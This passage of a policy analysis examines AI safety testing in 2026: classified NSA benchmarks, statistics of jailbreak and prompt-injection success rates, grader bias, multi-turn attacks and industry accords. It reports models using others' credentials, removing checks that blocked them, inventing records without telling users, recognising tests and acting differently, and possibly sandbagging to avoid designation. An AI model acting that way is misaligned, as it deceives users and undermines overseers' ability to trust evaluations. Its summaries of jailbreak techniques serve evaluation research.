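The president couldn't lawfully have made the reviews compulsory through this order. Just Security, a law and policy journal, explains that a licensing system would need authority from an existing statute, which the order doesn't invoke, or a new law from Congress. Courts would probably block a system that had neither.

The government has other ways to pressure a company. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which it lifted on 30 June (dates from Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). Because of the dispute, parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to, and did not launch it more widely until July.

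The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because a company that has watched a rival lose its market for weeks is unlikely to refuse a request. The think tank is a firm critic of Trump, but OpenAI's explanation supports the claim that government requests now affect releases. There is less evidence about the classified benchmark. Both interventions came before the framework was complete, so officials must have acted on some other basis. A published threshold might have limited their discretion.

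Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, the head of the Abundance Institute, who also objects to the label itself. He argues that a company can decline to hand over its model but not the designation, which rests on a benchmark it "can't see or contest". He is right about models already on sale, which the NSA can test like any other customer. Before release, the agency would normally need the developer's help to run the benchmark, so a company that declined to take part would probably avoid the label for a while. It would also lose the chance to learn early how the government saw its model.

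### One agency as author and judge

The NSA helps write the benchmark, and its Director decides which models meet the threshold. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu argues that combining the two roles leaves nobody outside the agency with the expertise to catch a mistake. If the NSA designates a harmless model, the developer loses time and the government wastes effort. If it misses a dangerous one, the public gets the model without the precautions it needed. Liu also expects companies to lose interest in a scheme when they can't examine its tests or check that it treats competitors consistently.

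The NSA has another interest in the outcome because it uses these models itself. A presidential memorandum of 5 June told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. Defense One cites a New York Times report that the NSA was already using versions of Mythos experimentally, to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The agency therefore values the same skill that makes a model dangerous to release. Nobody has shown that this interest affected a designation, but using an outside assessor would make it easier to dismiss the suspicion that it had.

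Liu's candidates are federally funded research and development centres, which are typically run by universities or nonprofits and work mainly for a government sponsor. She names four, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They have secure facilities and staff who already do classified cyber work. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money.

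The full proposal, which also appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, has five steps:

1. The agencies named in the order write the classified benchmark.
2. A developer volunteers a model, the Defense Department assigns it to a centre, and the developer gives the centre access directly.
3. The centre runs the benchmark in an isolated environment and keeps the full logs and code versions.
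4. It sends its sponsor a classified report on the method, results and limitations. For each standard, it finds that the model exceeds the threshold, doesn't exceed it, or is undetermined.
5. The Director of the NSA makes the final decision, using the centre's report.

The "undetermined" verdict is a good idea, because a model's failure to complete a hacking task may mean only that the testers had too little time or a badly configured agent, as the institutes found with o1 in 2024. Liu also suggests that the centres might check whether safeguards withstand repeated jailbreak attempts, which would add the adversarial test that section 3 lacks.

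She models the arrangement on FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. Accredited assessors report how well a service meets federal standards, but an agency official decides whether to accept the risk. The comparison is limited because a cloud company can read the standards and dispute an assessor's finding, whereas an AI developer still could not see the benchmark.

The centres would also be more independent of the companies than of the government. Agencies with duties under the order sponsor all four, and the NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would assign the work. A centre could catch a faulty test run or an inconsistent score, but it might hesitate to tell its sponsor that the threshold was in the wrong place, a task Liu's plan doesn't give it anyway.

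She roughly estimates the cost at $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. Even the lowest annual figure, $20 million, is twice what CAISI received in fiscal 2026.

The administration has since taken a different approach to outside checks. On 3 December, officials met companies that had signed a voluntary AI accord with the White House, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor the safety of their models. The developers will presumably pay these auditors, which creates the conflict of interest that Liu wanted to avoid, and the auditors won't check the NSA's decisions.

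### What has to stay secret

There are good reasons to keep parts of a test like this secret. If the questions are published, developers may train models on them to raise their scores. If the test measures dangerous skills, a company that wants to avoid designation may instead be tempted to train its model to fail the known tasks. Attackers can also learn from published tests. A realistic hacking task may contain a working method for breaking into a kind of system that people still use, and a set of nuclear questions would show which problems a weapons builder has to solve.

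The first of these reasons justifies keeping questions private, but not necessarily classifying them. In October 2026, Scale AI, which builds data sets and tests for AI, released the results of DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*) that governments need tests of their own because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. Scale held the data back but disclosed the number of questions, who had reviewed them and how well the best models did.

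Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues for wider secrecy. Its columnist concedes that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods, and that secrecy doesn't inspire confidence. But he thinks the science is too young for anyone to certify a model as safe. He sees the framework mainly as a way for the government to learn early what new models can do, which is useful for both attack and defence and which it would want to keep private anyway. His argument is persuasive for keeping the findings secret but much less so for the rules, since a foreign intelligence service gains little from knowing how a developer can appeal.

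Export controls offer a precedent for separating public rules from classified methods. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that the government should review powerful models before release. She points out that for decades it has published the encryption key lengths and hardware performance levels at which export rules apply, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Companies could work out their obligations without seeing those methods. The table applies the same division to a classified AI test, drawing partly on her proposals.

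| Part of the test | Reason to hide it | What the government could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Developers could train on them, and attackers could learn from them | The number of tasks and the skills they cover |
| Exact threshold | A developer could tune a model to score just below it | The kinds of capability that trigger a review |
| Testing conditions | Details of tools may reveal an agency's methods | Time, number of attempts, and whether safeguards were on |
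| Result for one model | It may expose a flaw that nobody has repaired | Yearly totals of reviews, their length and their outcomes |
| Choice of trusted partners | Some partners may not want attackers to know they have the model | The criteria for eligibility |

The threshold is the hardest of these to settle. De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict, before they finish training a model, whether the government will review it. Publishing a precise score would make that possible, but companies could then aim to stay under it. Describing the relevant skills publicly while keeping the cut-off secret seems the better compromise, although developers near the cut-off would still have to guess.

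She also proposes that developers be allowed to release a model when the review period expires unless the government invokes a specific legal power, and that they receive written reasons and a right of appeal to another authority. These measures would not require the NSA to reveal any test questions.

Others have asked for more openness without opposing the NSA's role. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd praised the agency's expertise but urged the White House to let CAISI keep publishing its research where possible, because developers and other researchers build on it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the administration to release the framework itself.

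UK AISI was fairly open about its testing of much the same kind of skill that the NSA's benchmark is meant to measure. It published the attempts, times and costs from Zero Energy, its simulated company network.

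## How far the testing methods can be trusted

UK AISI's figures for Zero Energy show outsiders how much effort each break-in took. But even a well-documented figure may not support the conclusion people draw from it, such as that one company's agent is safer than another's. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) admits that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on tests somebody built.

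### When two success rates are comparable

If a malicious message has a 1% chance of hijacking an email agent on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, or 9.6% for 10 attempts and 63% for 100. Two laboratories testing the same attack on the same agent could therefore report 1% and 63% if one gives the success rate per attempt and the other gives the chance of success within 100 attempts.

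The formula doesn't hold when attackers learn from each refusal, or when some requests are much harder to get past a model than others, as UK AISI found with Claude. An average success rate doesn't show how much requests differ. The table shows three hypothetical sets of requests, each with an average success rate of 1% per attempt.

| How the 1% average arises | Broken within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 100 |
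|---|---|---|---|
| Every request works 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| Half the requests work 2% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 9.1% | 43% |
| One request in 100 always works, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Testers can't calculate the last column from the first, so they have to measure it, or at least record the result of each request to let someone else estimate it.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found this effect in an experiment on Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta. They sent it 100 harmful requests under 49 different settings, most of which changed how random its answers were, and collected 49 answers to each request under each setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of requests that worked at least once in 49 tries rose with randomness.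 Greater randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it gave others a small chance where they had almost none, and 49 tries are often enough for a request with a small chance to succeed at least once.

Chouldechova and colleagues also found published comparisons that ignored the number of tries. One study reported an 89% success rate for its own attack and 31% for a rival. It generated 392 answers to each request for its own attack and judged the most promising one, but generated only one answer for the rival. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. Both percentages may be accurate, but they don't show which attack is better. The researchers liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

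Plain repetition was a surprisingly strong attack. The researchers sent one Llama 2 model 160 supposedly harmful requests with no jailbreak, 50 times each at a very random setting, and 83% of the requests worked at least once. In an earlier study that used the same requests, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on that model, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different graders, so the figures are only roughly comparable. But a tester who reports a jailbreak's success rate over 50 attempts should also report the rate for sending each plain request 50 times. Otherwise readers may credit the jailbreak with successes that repetition alone would have produced.

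Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for a meaningful comparison of two attack success rates. Both rates must estimate the same kind of quantity (conceptual coherence), and each must estimate it accurately (measurement validity). To meet the first requirement, testers define in advance what counts as success, the range of goals an attacker might have, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's budget and access. A success rate then estimates the probability that an attack with a goal from that range would succeed under those conditions.

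Test sets often fail the validity condition because their requests don't match the stated goals. A set of 160 requests was supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, but one request only asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests on political activities, one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were acceptable. A model may get a bad score for properly answering such requests.

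All six researchers work for Microsoft, which promised in May 2026 to develop more reproducible methods with NIST. Microsoft might welcome doubts about comparisons because its own products face these tests, but the argument rests on arithmetic and on experiments with public models that others can repeat. The experiments with Llama 2 don't show how often current models fail, but the objection to comparing results from unequal numbers of attempts applies to any model.

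### What it means to find nothing

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to hijack the email agent and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 1%, all 300 would fail only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 1%. They can't conclude that the rate is zero. If it were 0.5%, all 300 attempts would still fail about 22% of the time, and a criminal who sent 10,000 such emails could expect around 50 successes.

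The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, puts the upper limit on the success rate at about 3 divided by n after n attempts that all fail. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a success. That is feasible for software but not for a small team of specialists who write each attack by hand.

The calculation also fails if the attempts resemble each other. Suppose the 300 attempts were 10 ideas, each worded 30 ways, and all the wordings of an idea succeeded or failed together. The testers would then have 10 independent results, and the upper limit would be about 26%. The hijacking competitions had the same problem with near-duplicates.

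The upper limit covers only attacks like those the testers tried. If they attacked the email agent only in English, another 10,000 English attempts would not show how often attacks in Korean would succeed. Majumdar and colleagues report that most AI testing is limited to English and that most AI experts overlook threats from insiders. In their review, Srivastava and colleagues describe a Chinese-language test set that exposed weaknesses English sets had missed. A report of zero successes should therefore list the languages, tools and types of attacker the test covered, as well as the number of attempts.

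When experts spend six weeks attacking an agent without success, no formula can convert that result into an upper limit on how often attacks would succeed, because skilled testers don't choose their attacks at random. Their failure may still be better evidence that the agent resists attack than the failure of 300 stored prompts, because experts adapt to the agent and try what seems most likely to work. An honest report of the result describes the testers' effort and expertise.

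OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet. OpenAI combines fixed tests with monitoring of real use and with "auditor agents", AI systems that search for misbehaviour. These agents have a large computing budget and change the task or environment after seeing how the model responds. They caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

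Each of these discoveries proves, without statistics, that a problem exists. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this kind of red teaming from their criticism because a tester who only wants examples of failure makes no claim about failure rates. But the auditors' successes don't show how often models misbehave in ordinary work. OpenAI can look for that in its monitoring data, though rare failures may take a long time to appear there and monitors may miss some.

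### Whether different testers get the same answer

CAISI and UK AISI scored the same jailbreak on the same Claude model by different rules in 2024. A different scoring method can reverse which of two models appears safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based grader put a jailbreak's success rate at 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a grader built on ChatGPT put it at 64% against Haiku and 36% against Sonnet.

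A grader can cause such errors even when its overall accuracy is the same for both models. The expected success rate is the grader's hit rate times the true success rate, plus its false-alarm rate times the true failure rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of all attacks really succeed on each of two systems, and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. Their figures imply the following:

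| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Successes the grader recognises | 76% | 90% |
| Failures the grader scores as successes | 16% | 30% |
| Grader's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

The 14-point gap comes entirely from the grader. In a similar real case, researchers found that two automated graders often mistook a distinctive safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

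Testers need to check a grader separately for each model and each type of attack. In 2024, UK AISI checked answers that a grader had marked "compliant", which could reveal refusals scored as compliance. To find compliant answers scored as refusals, staff would also have to review a sample of the answers marked as refusals.

AI graders have predictable weaknesses. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports Anthropic's warning that a grader may prefer longer answers or models from its own developer. The grader may also rate an answer as safe because it contains a warning, even if harmful instructions follow. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is also concerned that testers who automate scoring may drift towards measuring whatever a machine can score easily. For example, it is easy to automate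 a check of whether an email agent sent a message, but much harder to automate a judgement about whether the agent misled its user.

The Network's guidance excludes red teaming, but one of its members has since discussed adversarial tests in the AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the Canadian government's website. The post recommends that evaluators report the model's settings, the grader's version and instructions, the extent of human checking, and any ties to the developer. It also recommends confidence intervals for almost every evaluation. If a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, the 95% confidence interval for its score runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that gets 87 right may be no better.

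These intervals cover only the chance variation in which questions the testers used. They don't account for a biased grader or the model's settings. When Cisco, a maker of network and security products, tested xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, attacks spread over several messages succeeded 88.3% of the time with the model's reasoning mode off and 43.5% with it on, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. Two laboratories could therefore report results for "Grok 4.1 Fast" that differ by 45 points, and both be right. Cisco's researchers found no sign of this difference in any public benchmark or model documentation they reviewed.

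### Single prompts and long conversations

Cisco mainly wanted to compare single-message attacks with attacks that develop over a conversation. It sent 15 models a total of 30,090 single prompts and held 1,456 adversarial conversations with them. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) lists the techniques that determined the outcome of most of the conversations, including role-play, gradual escalation and splitting a harmful task into parts.

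| Model | Success rate, single prompts | Success rate, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Gemini did better than Nova Micro on single prompts but worse in conversations, and both gaps are far too large to be chance. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus also change places, but that may be chance. If Cisco divided its conversations evenly among the models, each had about 97, which gives Claude's 16.2% a margin of error of roughly seven points and GPT's 24.7% a margin of nearly nine.

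Nova Micro's result points to a problem with the comparison. An attacker who can continue after a failed first message can't do worse than one who has to stop there. Since the multi-message attacks succeeded less often, Cisco's two tests must have differed in something besides length, perhaps the opening messages, the harms requested or the scoring. The study gives good reason to distrust rankings based on single prompts, which several widely used benchmarks rely on, but it doesn't measure how much danger a longer conversation adds. Cisco also sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in finding that models aren't secure on their own.

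In November 2026, Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about conversations. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, by Ryan, quotes the company as saying that a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Business Standard describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. The user's questions could each be innocent, but together they suggest preparation for a romance scam.

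Anthropic tests such cases by having one AI model play the user and respond to the model under test. The conversation can then take a different course each time, as it would with a real person. The model under test fails the whole conversation if it gives a single inappropriate reply.

It is reasonable to count a conversation as a failure if any reply is inappropriate, since a scammer needs only one useful answer, but this rule makes the failure rate depend on the conversation's length. If each reply had an independent 2% chance of being inappropriate, a model would fail 18% of ten-reply conversations and 33% of twenty-reply ones. A testing standard would have to fix the length or have testers report failures by turn. It would also have to identify the model playing the user, because a more persistent simulated user will produce more failures. Unscripted conversations make a test more realistic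 but harder for another laboratory to repeat.

Anthropic also objects to using refusals alone as a measure of safety. A model that refuses every message about suicide would score perfectly on a refusal test but give no help to a person in crisis. Attack success rates have the same weakness, because a developer can reduce them to zero by making the product useless. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring needless refusals as well as harmful compliance. For the email agent, testers could report both how often attacks succeed and how often the agent ignores a legitimate instruction from its user.

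### The model and the product around it

Cisco tested the models without the filters, monitoring and limits on what a model can do that customer products usually have. A high success rate in these tests therefore doesn't show that the same attack would work on a well-protected product. Cisco's researchers conclude from the results that companies need to add such protections.

A low attack success rate also does not show that a product is safe. Sinha and colleagues explain that individually safe components can be vulnerable in combination, and that engineers can build a secure system from insecure components if they add the right controls. An email agent's model might resist nearly every malicious message, while a badly configured tool lets anyone read the mailbox without involving the model. UK AISI found configuration errors of this general kind when it tested OpenAI's products from end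 to end in 2025.

The distinction matters more for agents than for chatbots. Anthropic describes a test of a coding agent as giving the model tools, a task and an environment, which the agent changes as it works. The result depends on all of these together. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, prompting them as a user would. Those methods don't carry over easily to an agent that can take actions such as sending email.

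Majumdar and colleagues propose that red teams attack the model and also examine the whole system at seven stages, from the original idea to its retirement, including whether the task needs AI at all. Examining the whole system catches more problems, but the results apply to only one product. Testing the model alone is less realistic, but the results are useful to every company that builds on it. In joint testing, a government institute with limited staff could reasonably concentrate on models, as long as it doesn't present the results as a verdict on the products.

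### Models that recognise a test

A test can also be unrealistic in ways that let the model recognize it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. It might appear in the model's written reasoning, or researchers might detect it only by examining the model's internal activity.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines the company's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used automated audits to look for misbehaviour, then had an AI investigator inspect the model's internal activity during each audit. An AI judge scored the findings from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32%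 for Opus 5.

cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without one, readers don't know whether to adjust the audit results up or down, or by how much. The 43% also depends on an AI judge's reading of another AI system's findings, so the increase could partly reflect better detection. Anthropic acknowledges the general problem. Among the limitations in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

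In one OpenAI study, models that often engaged in "metagaming", roughly reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. People tend to assume the opposite, that a model behaves better when it detects that it is being watched, so tests make it look too safe. OpenAI suggests that the result is partly due to what a model infers about the test's purpose. For example, a model might treat an artificial warning as an obstacle in a puzzle that it is supposed to get round.

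Models that scored better in OpenAI's tests tended to behave better in real use. If that holds more widely, tests can rank models fairly well even when their estimated failure rates are wrong. That would help someone comparing two products, but not a regulator that wants to set a maximum failure rate of 1%. The evidence is limited to one company's study of one type of behaviour in its own models.

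Developers can make tests harder for models to recognise by building them from real work. OpenAI takes past conversations, removes identifying details, and has different models continue from the same point. For agents, another model simulates the tools' responses, based on records of the original session. Inconsistencies in these responses can still reveal that the session is a test, so OpenAI also compares test results with behaviour in live use.

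Outside testers can't make that last comparison alone because they don't have the developer's usage records. A government institute could design an excellent test and still not know whether it predicts anything. This is a strong reason for joint work. A standard could have the developer run the comparison and share the result with the institute. The institute would still need a way to check the figures, such as access to a sample of the records under suitable privacy rules.

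### When developers train against a test

A fixed test is most informative when it is new, before its questions reach a model's training data. The AAIMES Network post explains that developers can use published questions to generate many similar ones for training, so removing exact copies from the data doesn't solve the problem. It recommends withholding part of every test, and notes that this part must be large to reduce the risk substantially.

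The private part can also reveal whether training has distorted the public score. Suppose published attacks hijack the email agent 2% of the time, while equally difficult withheld attacks hijack it 15% of the time. The developer has probably trained the agent on the published attacks or very similar ones. If both rates are 2%, the public score is more believable. This comparison works only if the published and withheld attacks are equally difficult, so the testers should divide one pool of attacks at random instead of publishing the easy ones.

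Using a withheld test can reveal it to the developer. When an institute sends its attacks to a model on the developer's servers, the developer receives every prompt. The institute can ask the developer to delete the prompts, or it can run the model in an environment the institute controls. Both options require the developer's cooperation, so agreements about access should also cover what happens to the test afterwards.

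Developers can legitimately train on attacks that testers have found, and users of the email agent are safer if last year's malicious messages no longer work on it. But the improved score isn't evidence that the agent resists attacks nobody has tried yet. Sinha and colleagues recommend recording a general class of weakness separately from the particular attacks that exploit it, which would help testers write new attacks on a class that a developer claims to have fixed.

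A test can become less useful as models improve, even if nobody trains on it. OpenAI reports that more capable models are better at spotting inconsistent tool responses and invented data, so an environment that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. A test can also become so easy that it no longer separates the best models, which the International Network calls saturation. Anthropic warns that a model can also pass a test without the behaviour it is meant to measure, for instance if the model can find the answers in the test environment.

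Replacing the test solves these problems, but the new results can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Examination boards face the same difficulty when they write new exams each year, and red teams could borrow one of their solutions by running the old and new sets of attacks on the same few models before retiring the old set. If the new set succeeds twice as often against all of them, it is probably harder to resist, so a later model's higher failure rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model is less safe. Any adjustment for this difference will be rough, because an attack's difficulty varies from model to model.

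### Whether the field is ready for standards

Some experts doubt that anyone should standardise methods with so many known faults. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described the measurement science of AI safety as "still relatively immature" in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. Majumdar and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the field lacked consensus on the scope, structure and assessment criteria of AI red teaming. An official standard could turn today's unreliable practices into requirements that take years to change, and companies would have a reason to optimise their products for those requirements.

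Chouldechova and colleagues show that comparisons between models can be misleading even if every laboratory uses the same attacks, settings and grader, because the grader may make different mistakes on different models. A common procedure would remove many causes of disagreement but not this one, and people might be less inclined to question a result that has official status.

Cisco's proposals show the danger of fixing thresholds early. Cisco suggests that developers hold a release for further review if the model gets more than three percentage points worse against the most successful types of attack. With only about 100 conversations per model, a change of three points could easily be due to chance. Cisco also proposes a manual review if the attack success rates for single prompts and conversations differ by more than 15 points, which they did for eight of the 15 models. But a model that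 failed 60% of the time in both tests would have no gap and would avoid that review.

Others think that waiting also does harm, because developers and institutes are already testing models and will go on using incompatible methods. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews with more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society, and on a workshop where participants ranked possible projects. They placed specifications for rigorous red teaming second for cost-effectiveness, behind a shared collection of security resources, but outside the top ten for importance. They therefore seem to have considered the specifications an inexpensive improvement more than an urgent one.

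The ranking deserves some caution because three of the report's authors work for Irregular, the testing company whose faulty scenario let models reach real systems. Irregular also helped design the interviews and workshop, and the report discloses that the company could profit from a larger market for red teaming. RAND, a research organisation that employs several of the other authors, had independent reviewers check whether these interests had influenced the recommendations.

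Sinha and colleagues also favour written procedures now, despite the objection that AI is changing too quickly for a structure borrowed from computer security. The objection is persuasive against a fixed list of attacks, which may be out of date within months, but much weaker against a rule that testers must agree on the scope before they start, because that rule doesn't depend on which attacks currently work.

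The AAIMES Network post says evaluators should, at a minimum, state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact system tested, the limitations and any conflicts of interest. It supports report templates, including one from CAISI, but warns that overly rigid requirements could encourage gaming or limit innovation. For jailbreaks, it recommends that evaluators give full details to developers and trusted government bodies and only a general description to the public.

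Standardising reports and procedures first is the better course, and the sceptics' evidence supports it. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often defined success ambiguously and left the calculation out of the published code. They also found that researchers often can't correct a faulty comparison unless the original testers kept very detailed records. A requirement to record every attempt, with its settings, the model's answer and the grader's decision, would be useful however the disputes over scoring end. Researchers who later found a flaw in the grader could rescore the old answers, which they couldn't do from a published percentage alone.

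Requiring detailed records does not ensure that a test was strong. A regulator that receives the report still has to decide whether the attackers tried hard enough. Detailed records also cost money to produce and protect, which a small nonprofit can less easily afford than OpenAI or Microsoft. The International Network has left open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. If they don't, independent testers may be able to afford fewer tests, and developers would then supply an even larger share of the evidence about their own products.

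## Setting standards after the agreements are in force

Governments and developers have usually committed to testing before anyone published a method. The table compares nine such commitments. A method counts as public once outsiders can read how the testers work, even if they couldn't repeat the test.

| Commitment | First public method | Gap in months | Who writes it | Threshold | After a bad result | Are results public? |
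|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order on AI, October 2023 | Draft misuse guidance, July 2024 | 9 | NIST, with outside comments | Each developer sets its own | NIST advises changing or delaying the release | If the developer chooses |
| Nuclear tests of Claude, from April 2024 | Anthropic's account, 2025 | At least 12 | Anthropic and the NNSA | None published | Anthropic built a classifier | Only the classifier's error rates |
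| US memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | Joint report on Claude, November 2024 | 3 | CAISI and UK AISI | None published | Voluntary repairs | In detail in 2024, sparsely in 2025 |
| Hijacking competition, spring 2025 | Rules for participants, at the start | 0 | Gray Swan and UK AISI | None | Sponsors receive the attacks | Yes, with some models unnamed |
| EU duty to test, August 2025 | Code of Practice, July 2025 | −1 | 13 experts, advised by developers and others | Each developer sets its own | A new risk assessment, with fines for breaking the law | Summaries at most |
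| Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | None listed by NIST in mid-November | More than 6 | CAISI, with Microsoft for its own agreement | None published | Voluntary improvements | No |
| Order on classified tests, June 2026 | None, and no plan to publish | Open | The NSA, Treasury and CISA | Secret | Trusted partners may get the model early | No |
| Pledges to host embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Terms of access only | More than 2 | Each company and its evaluators | None published | Not stated | Partly, after redactions |
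| White House accord, September 2026 | None known by early December | More than 2 | The companies that signed | None | The company fixes the problem | No duty to publish |

Gray Swan had to publish its rules before anyone could compete, and CAISI and UK AISI only had to write up a test they had just run. Even when the gap is short, the method can still be incomplete. The European Code came out three weeks before the duty began, but it lets developers choose the number of attempts and the scoring rule. ISO and IEC were still drafting their red-teaming specification a year later. NIST's misuse guidance was still a draft in March 2026, 29 months after Biden's order.

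Thresholds are even rarer than methods. In all nine cases, no one outside the company has published a test result at which it must hold back a model. The NSA has presumably chosen a threshold for its classified benchmark, but outsiders can't see it, and a model that crosses it can still go on sale.

### The case for signing first

In March 2024, five months before the first US memoranda, lawmakers and executives were settling on a plan to test powerful models for danger. Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation nonprofit METR, warned in TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* that the plan might rely on safety tests that didn't exist yet. Testers can't develop those tests properly without access, which makes it difficult to finish them before signing agreements, even though her warning could be a reason to do so.

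Researchers can practise on models that anyone can download, but these lack a company's filters, account monitoring and internal logs. An outsider who attacks the email agent sees only that it didn't forward the bank's messages. The model may have ignored the malicious instruction, or a filter may have removed the email before the model read it. A tester needs the developer's logs to tell which happened, and the developer needs to know before deciding which part to strengthen.

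Testers also learn what they need only after they start. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, planned to investigate at OpenAI for two days but spent six days there over three visits, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers pointed out gaps. It would have been hard to list those records in a contract beforehand.

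Loose terms also let the parties change what they test as the technology changes. CAISI first evaluated OpenAI's models for cyber, chemical, biological and similar capabilities. The two later expanded their partnership to product security, as OpenAI described in 2025, and CAISI found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI released that product eleven months after signing the memorandum, so a detailed protocol from 2024 would probably have left it out.

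These are good reasons to sign before the method is finished, but not to leave out terms that don't depend on it. In August 2024, the parties could already have promised to report the number of attempts behind every success rate and to retest after each repair. They may have done so, but NIST's announcement didn't mention either promise.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and keeps them from hacking other systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee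 of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

The accord contains no test method. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it also names no common auditor, and that the companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Microsoft, which promised CAISI in May to help make adversarial testing more reproducible, is not among the six signatories. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026), the accord mentions no penalty for companies that break their promises, and they can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

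An outside auditor could satisfy the accord without trying to break through a developer's safeguards. Checking that a company keeps logs, reviews its alerts and reports to its board is useful, but it doesn't show whether a determined attacker could get past those safeguards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai's company sells audits of this kind and would benefit from stricter rules, but readers can confirm the omission in the accord itself.

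The companies are due to hire their auditors by the end of December, apparently before they have a common standard for the auditors to apply. A new group of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force, must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Trump announced the group on 4 October, so its report is due around the start of February 2027.

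### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI had made a more specific promise in September to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for a time and can see internal records and unreleased models. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to give them "employee-like access."

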